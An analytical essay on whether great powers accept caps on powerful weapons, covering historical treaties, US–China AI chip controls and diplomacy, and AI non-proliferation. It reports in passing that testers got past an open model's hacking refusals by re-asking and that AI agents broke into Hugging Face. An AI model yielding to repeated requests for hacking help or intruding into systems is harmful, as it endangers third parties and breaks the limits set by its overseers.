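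The members of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty arguably gave up less than it seems. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three reasons for limiting weapons. Some people want disarmament for its own sake, and others want stability, meaning fewer weapons that reward whoever strikes first. Governments also seek advantage, by limiting a rival more than themselves or by banning what the rival does best. The treaty gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home. Congress was also reluctant to pay for the fleet the navy had planned, so the United States was partly giving up ships it might never have finished.

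Five great powers accepted a binding cap on the leading weapon of their day, with no inspectors. The treaty limited the size and number of ships but left designers free to improve engines, armour and gunnery, so the claim can still be defended, but only on a strict reading.

### Missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites against missiles, and later only one. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't count it as a case of great powers accepting a cap on themselves because it limited deployment, because missile defences of that period would not have changed the strategic balance, and because the United States left once the technology began to look viable.

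Their first reason is only partly right. In Article V, each side agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. American negotiators told the Senate that "develop" applied from the field testing of a prototype, which the other side could observe, so laboratory research remained legal. Even so, the two superpowers barred themselves for thirty years from taking whole classes of weapon beyond the laboratory.

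Their second reason relies on hindsight. Maurer shows that Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought American electronics and computing would produce better missile defences than anything the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites. That August the Senate approved funds for its first phase only after Vice President Agnew broke a 50–50 tie. By the autumn Laird and Packard were convinced that Congress would not let them build the full system soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold Moscow to the same low level. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and the Soviets accepted the principle immediately.

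Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger regretted the offer when the Senate seemed ready to fund more sites after all. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. It later wanted thousands of interceptors, placed beside every American missile silo, while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal limits.

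For Laird and Packard, at least, the wish to preserve an American lead in this debate outweighed the fear that a rival would cheat. Officials who wanted a complete ban argued that it would also be the easiest to verify, because any test would be a violation. Laird and Packard agreed that the Soviets could cheat more easily on a treaty that permitted some testing, but they still preferred one because it would keep American options open. They also insisted on a withdrawal clause.

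They eventually got roughly what they wanted. By the late 1990s many of their successors thought the technology was ready, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. This supports Emery-Xu and his co-authors' claim about how such caps end. But the treaty also shows that a powerful state may accept a cap on a technology in which it expects to lead if its own legislature won't yet let it use that lead.

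### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The evidence that nuclear weapons served as a substitute is much stronger here because it comes from the time itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who thought biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the treaty banned something the United States had already given up.

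The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but never accepted the cap in practice. It expanded its programme after signing, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. The Soviet Union built biological weapons although it had thousands of nuclear ones, so somebody in its leadership evidently did not think the bomb made them redundant. That weakens the argument that states gave up biological weapons because nuclear weapons were a substitute.

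The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to the kind of regime that Emery-Xu and colleagues say no great power has accepted for a powerful weapon. All five powers belong to it, it bans development as well as possession, and international inspectors visit military and industrial sites. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the convention as a precedent for international verification when they sort governance schemes into their grid, but they leave it out of their argument about great powers.

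They could fairly answer that poison gas was no longer powerful. Masks and protective suits had made it less effective, both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and in 1985, eight years before the convention, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. The inspections are also weaker than they look. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks would threaten national security.

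Other states, including Syria, have since violated the convention, but Egel and Vaynman point out that this didn't lead to widespread chemical warfare elsewhere. This is consistent with the claim, since a treaty on a weapon of limited value can survive some cheating.

### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is an important case because nuclear weapons are powerful and have no obvious substitute. A test ban caps how far these weapons can develop, even for the states that own them, because a state has great difficulty trusting a new design it can't explode.

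The American case fits the theory well. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests and was investing heavily in computer simulation, so a test ban would have preserved its lead in experience and hindered newcomers. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 anyway, and doubts about verification were among the main objections.

China had conducted only about 45 tests when it signed the test ban treaty, two months after its last test. On a simple reading of the theory, a state so far behind should have refused a treaty that would preserve the gap. But China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The great powers had largely observed the ban without being legally bound by all its terms, though in February 2026 American officials accused China of secret tests, which China denied.

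This treaty is probably the best candidate for an exception to the claim among nuclear treaties, but it is not a clear one because it never entered into force.

### What the appendix gets wrong

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe their appendix as a full list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, and they rely on it to show that no precedent exists. In several rows, the verification entry does not match the treaty.

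| Treaty | Verification according to the appendix | Verification in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| START I | National technical means | National technical means, data exchanges, about a dozen kinds of inspection and continuous monitoring at missile plants |
| New START | National technical means | National technical means, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | National technical means | National technical means and on-site inspections |
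| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | National technical means | Free access for observers to every station at any time |
| START II, 1993 | No provision | START I's system, with some extra inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | National technical means | No verification system, only consultation and complaints to the UN Security Council |

National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it can use without entering another country. The first five mistakes understate how much inspection great powers have accepted, and the last overstates it. The last also contradicts the paper's own text, which correctly says that the biological convention "does not include any verification provisions".

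The list also omits the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the cap on battleships to smaller warships, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It dates the three Hague declarations to 1889 instead of 1899.

None of this is a counterexample, because START I and New START mainly limited the number of weapons, regardless of who verified the limits. But the corrections weaken the supporting argument that major powers have been "unwilling to allow invasive monitoring regimes". American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk from 1988, first under the INF Treaty and later also under START I. Great powers have admitted foreign inspectors to sensitive military sites when an agreement specified where they could go and what they could look at.

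### Can the substitute condition ever fail?

Almost any weapon has a substitute if its job is described broadly enough. Offensive missiles could count as a substitute for missile defences, because the threat of retaliation also protects a country from attack. But if the job is to stop a missile already launched, missile defences have no substitute. Whether battleships had a substitute likewise depends on how their job is described. Cruisers and submarines could also sink merchant ships, but they couldn't replace a battleship in a fleet action.

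Emery-Xu and colleagues can also set a treaty aside because the weapon is not powerful, the treaty limits deployment rather than development, or a violation would not matter much. Each distinction is reasonable by itself, and the one between deployment and development is important. But together they could make it hard for a critic to find any treaty that counts against the claim.

A fairer test would count a substitute only if officials believed they had one when they signed. The biological convention passes, thanks to the British analysts. The Washington treaty probably doesn't, and the ABM Treaty is doubtful, because the American officials who knew most about the technology had high hopes for it. A substitute also shouldn't count if states turned to it only because of the treaty. The superpowers multiplied their warheads after SALT I partly because it had capped launchers.

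The condition implies that great powers should find it easier to give up weapons they can replace, and the chemical and biological conventions fit this. But a substitute isn't always enough. The United States, Russia and China have alternatives to anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs, but they stayed out of the treaties that ban those weapons.

A more serious problem is that few technologies meet the condition of being a powerful weapon with no substitute. Nuclear weapons do, and battleships in 1922 may have. If states have tried to cap almost no other such weapons, "no clear example" means only that they failed once or twice, which is much weaker evidence than a list of some forty treaties appears to provide. The claim is still literally true, but it rests mainly on the history of nuclear weapons.

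### When rivals agree, and how closely they watch each other

A larger collection of treaties helps explain why the same state may refuse a cap in one decade and sign it in the next. In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Not all of these are cases of great powers capping themselves, because she includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. She also sets aside the older question of whether such agreements merely record what powerful states already wanted.

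Vaynman (2026) examines when rivals sign agreements and why they sometimes admit inspectors and sometimes rely on self-reporting. She argues that agreements become more likely when a government grows less sure of its rival's intentions, especially after a change of leader, a reshuffle or public unrest in the rival's country.

- Hedging starts from a fairly good relationship. States that expected each other to show restraint had no need of a treaty, but when doubts arise they write the understanding down and add some light reporting.
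- Risking starts from hostility. A state that was certain its rival would cheat saw no point in an agreement. Once it is less certain, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with intensive monitoring.

Some invented numbers show how both can happen. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state if its rival keeps its word. If the rival cheats, the state loses 12 under an informal understanding, 8 under a treaty with self-reporting (which gives some warning) and 1 under a treaty with inspectors who catch the cheating early. Self-reporting costs 0.5 and inspection costs 3, mostly in exposed secrets. If *q* is the chance that the rival keeps its word, the three arrangements are worth

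informal: 10q − 12(1 − q)

self-reporting: 10q − 8(1 − q) − 0.5

inspection: 10q − (1 − q) − 3

| Chance that the rival complies | Informal | Self-reporting | Inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 | Informal understanding |
| 70% | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 | Treaty with self-reporting |
| 40% | −3.2 | −1.3 | 0.4 | Treaty with inspectors |
| 10% | −9.8 | −6.7 | −2.9 | No agreement |

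A state hedges when its confidence that a rival will comply falls from 90 to 70 per cent, and takes a risk when that confidence rises from 10 to 40 per cent, even though it still thinks the rival will probably cheat. Both results hold only narrowly, and with other numbers one or the other would not occur.

Vaynman opens her book with the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in Miami to settle the remaining issues, chiefly verification. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had noted in late 1986 that Reagan was in trouble at home after the Iran–Contra scandal and a Republican defeat in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks Soviet leaders must have wondered whether Washington was now serious about restraint, but she concedes that precise accounts are scarce, so this account of Soviet thinking is partly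 inference.

When an agreement grows out of hostility, it is also hard to tell whether uncertainty or hope led to it. A government that raises its estimate of the odds of a good outcome from 10 to 40 per cent becomes both less certain and more optimistic, and Gorbachev had given the Americans specific reasons for optimism. The two are easier to separate in the hedging cases, where agreement follows a loss of confidence.

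If she is right, great powers' resistance to caps depends partly on timing. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspection in the early 1980s and accepted it in 1987, though the weapons had not changed much in between.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and left the American and Russian nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. He argued that he couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

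Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, but both governments said they were keeping to the numerical limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). The cap lasted almost six years after inspections ended, which fits the argument about diminishing returns.

Before New START expired, Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer. He called the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated" and wanted a modernised treaty that included China. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate and complained that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. Russia replied that Britain and France should be included too.

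The talks that were supposed to follow have been slow to start. The Los Angeles Times reported on 6 February that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed to begin them as soon as possible (*Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no sense in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

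In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) gives two reasons for this kind of drift. Leaders have had no scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the consequences of failure vivid, and each government fears that if it looks eager for a deal, its rivals will demand concessions on something else, such as Ukraine.

China refuses for a different reason. According to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), Beijing says it will not negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and it wants them to make substantial cuts first. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and Fox News cites a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, or more than 5,000 on counts that probably include retired warheads.

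No simple formula would satisfy all three. A freeze would hold China to about 15 per cent of the American total, a far worse ratio than the 60 per cent that Japan accepted in 1922 and later rejected. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China go on building for years, which Washington wants to prevent. Inspection would probably also be riskier for China, because an enemy that learns where the weapons are has a better chance of destroying a small arsenal than a large one.

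Emery-Xu and his co-authors focus on leaders who fear losing their lead under a cap. China objects that a cap would make another country's lead permanent, much as India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States let a cap on its old rival lapse partly because a third power was rising outside it. With three powers, any cap that two can accept may look too loose or too tight to the third.

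Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but announced no limits. Officials had expected little, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Xi called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons and proposed a mechanism for crisis communication. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* quotes Trump as saying that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them". The White House said afterwards that the three countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to others.

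## Do the United States and China show these preferences over AI?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and rejects international regulation of AI, roughly as Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect of a leading state. China is harder to classify because it wants a world organisation for AI and objects to the chip controls, but hasn't offered to limit its own laboratories. Neither government has proposed a technology cap or an international monopoly.

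### How the American chip controls work

An export control is a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists the controlled chips and servers, and anyone who wants to send one to a restricted country or customer must first apply for a licence. The requirement also covers many chips made in foreign factories, because those factories rely on American software and machinery.

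BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It limited chips' computing power and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon designed chips for China with slower connections. A year later BIS closed that loophole by measuring performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended its license requirements to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were routing chips through other places.

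The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to general non-proliferation, since it would have rationed chips to most of the world, including many friendly countries. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists exemptions for certain allies and for small orders, such as those from universities. Nvidia complained that the rule would squander the American lead. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

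Trump's own policy has alternated between blocking and allowing chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a weak chip Nvidia had designed for China, and that summer it allowed them again. In December he said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much better chip, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own chips, and that he thought it was probably many years behind in doing so.

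By then Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese company train models on them over the internet, without the chips ever going to China. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

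BIS moved against this on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is

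12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

which matches the estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading laboratories train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule applies well below that level.

Several details make the rule harder to evade. Linked data centres count as one. If a data centre won't name its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the owner later rents them to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials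 will judge applications case by case. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The United States can enforce the rule without China's consent, but it needs help from third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies in those countries can avoid the licence requirement by filing monthly reports. The bureau has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

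Singapore had signed a declaration with the United States on protecting sensitive technologies only the day before. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the other signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They met under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that looks like the start of a suppliers' club.

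Washington may also have applied export controls to finished models. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Anthropic then withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. The letter reportedly left it unclear whether the control covered the models themselves or only their use. This account is second-hand, citing Bloomberg, and a footnote discloses that Claude largely wrote that part of the article. If the account is right, the government was willing to control models somewhat as it controls chips, at considerable cost to an American company.

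### What Washington says about international control

At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of what his administration now calls "super intelligence", or SI.

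Trump's usual reason, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), is that global governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. He is openly stating a wish to keep a lead, not a fear that a rival will cheat or capture an institution, although he may have that fear too.

He was less hostile to rules he could agree on with Xi Jinping alone. After the summit he said they both wanted moderate regulations for safety, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference the next day, he announced "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports both remarks.

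Two American analysts, Dodge and Hochberg, express the other two fears. They argue that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would enforce a treaty and Chinese courts would not. They also predict that China would use a world AI organisation to set rules to its own advantage. Their reasoning closely resembles what Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, but they want the United States to refuse, and their argument doesn't establish why the government did.

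### What China has asked for

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted the organisation at that year's APEC summit, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). A foreign ministry spokesman repeated in September 2026 that Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

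The organisation would promote cooperation and spread technology. It would not own anybody's chips, so none of this is an international monopoly in the sense of the 1946 plan. It would require little of China's laboratories, and China would probably have more influence in it than it has over the American controls.

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China has a "strong preference" for arms control on AI is therefore stronger than China's proposals support. They also argue that China is behind in AI, so slowing everyone down would help it. But China is behind in nuclear weapons too, and it refuses limits on those. It might welcome a common ceiling on AI that let it catch up and reject a freeze that kept it behind, but it has proposed neither a ceiling nor a freeze.

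China's objections to export controls are older and clearer. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed forming exclusive groups to keep other countries from developing AI. It also opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. India made similar objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as did China before it joined.

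In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slowing AI development. In its public account of that month's summit with Trump, Beijing said instead that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). Neither statement commits China to slowing development, and in its latest five-year plan it aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

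### Does China want non-proliferation at all?

In its 2023 initiative, China called on countries to keep terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI. Bessent named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject for talks. The two governments' interests probably overlap on this narrow point.

Chinese companies, however, release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone, including criminals, can download and run them. According to Singh, some Chinese developers worry that the United States will restrict or ban these models. A government that prioritized keeping AI away from non-state actors would presumably start by restricting its own companies' releases. Beijing seems to prefer rules against misusing AI to rules that limit its spread.

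China has little reason to support limits on the spread of AI between states when those limits treat it as an outsider. It already has the technology, and Bessent calls the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". By that measure China belongs among the insiders, but the American controls treat it more as CoCom treated the Soviet bloc.

China could change its mind if it caught up and felt secure, as it did about nuclear export controls, though that took a long time.

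### The September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for about eight hours of talks, partly about how their governments would notify each other of AI incidents. Xi then visited Washington. A White House fact sheet published late on 25 September announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but was noncommittal about the new name for AI.

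The governments did not say what counts as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without being told to. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

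War on the Rocks calls the arrangement a confidence-building measure, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It doesn't restrain either country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

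Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This would extend a 2024 understanding between the two countries that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, although the leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day that nobody can win a nuclear war (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). Bessent's account also does not specify which military actions are "major" or how much a human would have to do. Both armed forces are moving towards faster and more autonomous systems, and on 30 September the American secretary of war had announced a new Autonomous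 Warfare Command.

The reports from Shenzhen cover what the presidents discussed but do not describe a working session of the new dialogue. Experts who spoke to VOA beforehand had said that even a modest result, such as an exchange of information about recent incidents, would be a success.

Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was possible. It concerns how the two countries use AI and doesn't require either to slow down, and neither can easily check on the other. It resembles the norms of use in NPT+, except that one member, the United States, is trying to deny chips to the other, China. BIS issued its rule on remote access three days before the presidents met.

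### The states that asked for verification

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It began with 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore.

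The signatories want companies to test advanced models before release and give independent evaluators access. They want governments to agree on common standards and report serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring countries together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

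The call is weaker than a cap because it isn't binding, it names no thresholds, and the signatories do not explicitly ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. But it goes well beyond the American and Chinese dialogue, because outsiders would check what the leading laboratories are doing.

Neither the United States nor China signed, which fits the theory, since most of the states asking for verification have no frontier laboratories to open to inspection. But Britain, France, Japan and India, none of which leads in AI, did not sign either (The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)). Loyalty to Washington doesn't explain the pattern well, because Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica and still signed. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*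 (2026) points to India's long-standing worry that governance will make the gap between countries permanent, and to its wish to keep its options open. A state that still hopes to catch up may dislike limits as much as the leader does.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The United States has acted on AI as a state protecting its lead would, but other motives would also explain much of its record. These explanations predict different choices in three decisions.

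| Motive | Rejecting international limits | Restricting chips for China | Allowing H200 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lead | Expected | Expected | Unexpected, unless the chip is too weak to matter |
| Commercial interest | Expected | Unexpected | Expected |
| Doubt about the risks | Expected | No prediction | No prediction |
| Distrust of China in particular | Expected if China would be a member | Expected | Unexpected |

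Commercial interest clearly matters, and it may explain why the chip controls have gaps. Trump says he will not accept rules that destroy trillions of dollars of value, and his government takes a share of the revenue from the H200. But commercial interest can't explain why the controls exist, since they deprive Nvidia of some of its largest potential customers, and both administrations since 2022 have kept some version of them over the company's objections.

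Doubt about the risks would be enough to explain Washington's refusal of limits, because a government that doesn't believe AI is dangerous has no reason to cap it, whatever it thinks of its rivals. Trump has called the alarm about AI a "hoax", according to the Tribune. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Bessent blamed the company's management rather than the agents (Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*). Yet he also calls Chinese models dangerous and blames them for cyberattacks, so the doubt seems to apply mainly to risks from American AI. Since doubt could explain the refusal, the refusal is poor evidence that Washington fears cheating or capture. The theory would have direct support if Washington had seriously considered an international limit and then dropped it because it could not check on China, but it has never done so.

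Domestic politics explains the timing of the November rule better than its content. Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes Commerce as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. According to Bessent, four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Commerce had not done so (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*). Megaspeed says it complies with the law. China's internal debates are much harder to see, so it is hard to know whether similar disputes shape its position.

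Distrust of China is the hardest motive to separate from the wish to protect a lead, because China is both the main rival and the state most likely to catch up. US treatment of friendly countries helps a little to distinguish the two. Kroenig's findings on nuclear weapons would suggest limits on friends too, and the Diffusion Rule would have restricted many friendly countries' access to chips, but Trump abandoned it. The remaining restrictions on places like Singapore and Malaysia are meant to keep China from getting chips or access to them.

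The current policy is therefore good evidence that the United States will sacrifice money and goodwill to stay ahead of one rival, but weaker evidence that it values non-proliferation for its own sake. The clearest test would be whether Washington kept selling chips to a friendly country that was trying to build AI systems as capable as the American ones.

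## Would non-proliferation be enough for AI?

Powerful states accept non-proliferation largely because it requires them to give up little, so their acceptance is not evidence of how much danger it removes. A government could keep advanced chips from its rivals for twenty years and still suffer a catastrophe in one of its own laboratories.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the value of non-proliferation for AI depends on three conditions, and that nobody can yet say whether any of them holds. First, outsiders should be able to enjoy the benefits without receiving the technology, because otherwise they won't tolerate the regime. Second, the technology should favour destruction over defence, since there is little point in confining something that mostly protects people. Third, the incentive to take dangerous risks should fall as the technology matures. This condition matters most for whether non-proliferation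 is enough, because if the incentive doesn't fall, those who have the technology will keep taking dangerous risks, however few they are.

### Benefits without the technology

AI seems well suited to sharing of this kind. A company can spend heavily to train a model, keep it on its own servers and sell answers over the internet for as little as a few cents each. A hospital in Nairobi can then use the model without holding a copy. A regime would also restrict only a tiny share of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an estimate he made with colleagues that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips, so a rule about them need not affect phones, cars or office computers.

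In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI agents to do so much of the economy's work that a country's power will depend on how many advanced chips it has. If they are right, a state without its own chips would depend on foreign ones for much of its economy's work.

Selling access also gives customers a way to copy what they are using.

### Files are harder to control than chips

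Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It doesn't have to steal a file or smuggle a chip, and its questions can look much like a paying customer's. Sequoia Capital, a firm that invests in AI companies, thinks distillation explains only part of the strength of Chinese models but shortens the expensive final stage of reaching the frontier. It expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive but not to stop it where a state is involved. Two aims of NPT+ therefore conflict, because the access that compensates outsiders also helps them catch up.

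Published models are harder still to contain. A supplier can stop selling chips to a customer and expect the customer to fall behind as its old chips go out of date. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can copy the file and the developer can't recall it. Users can also remove many of the safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

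Developers who keep their model weights private can still lose them to thieves. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, roughly the level needed to stop organised cybercriminals. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies could learn to keep out terrorists but not a superpower. Trying to keep out a superpower would take years, and companies would have to remove many of their Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies.

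AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by several months. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models released in 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap in hacking narrowed or widened over the summer.

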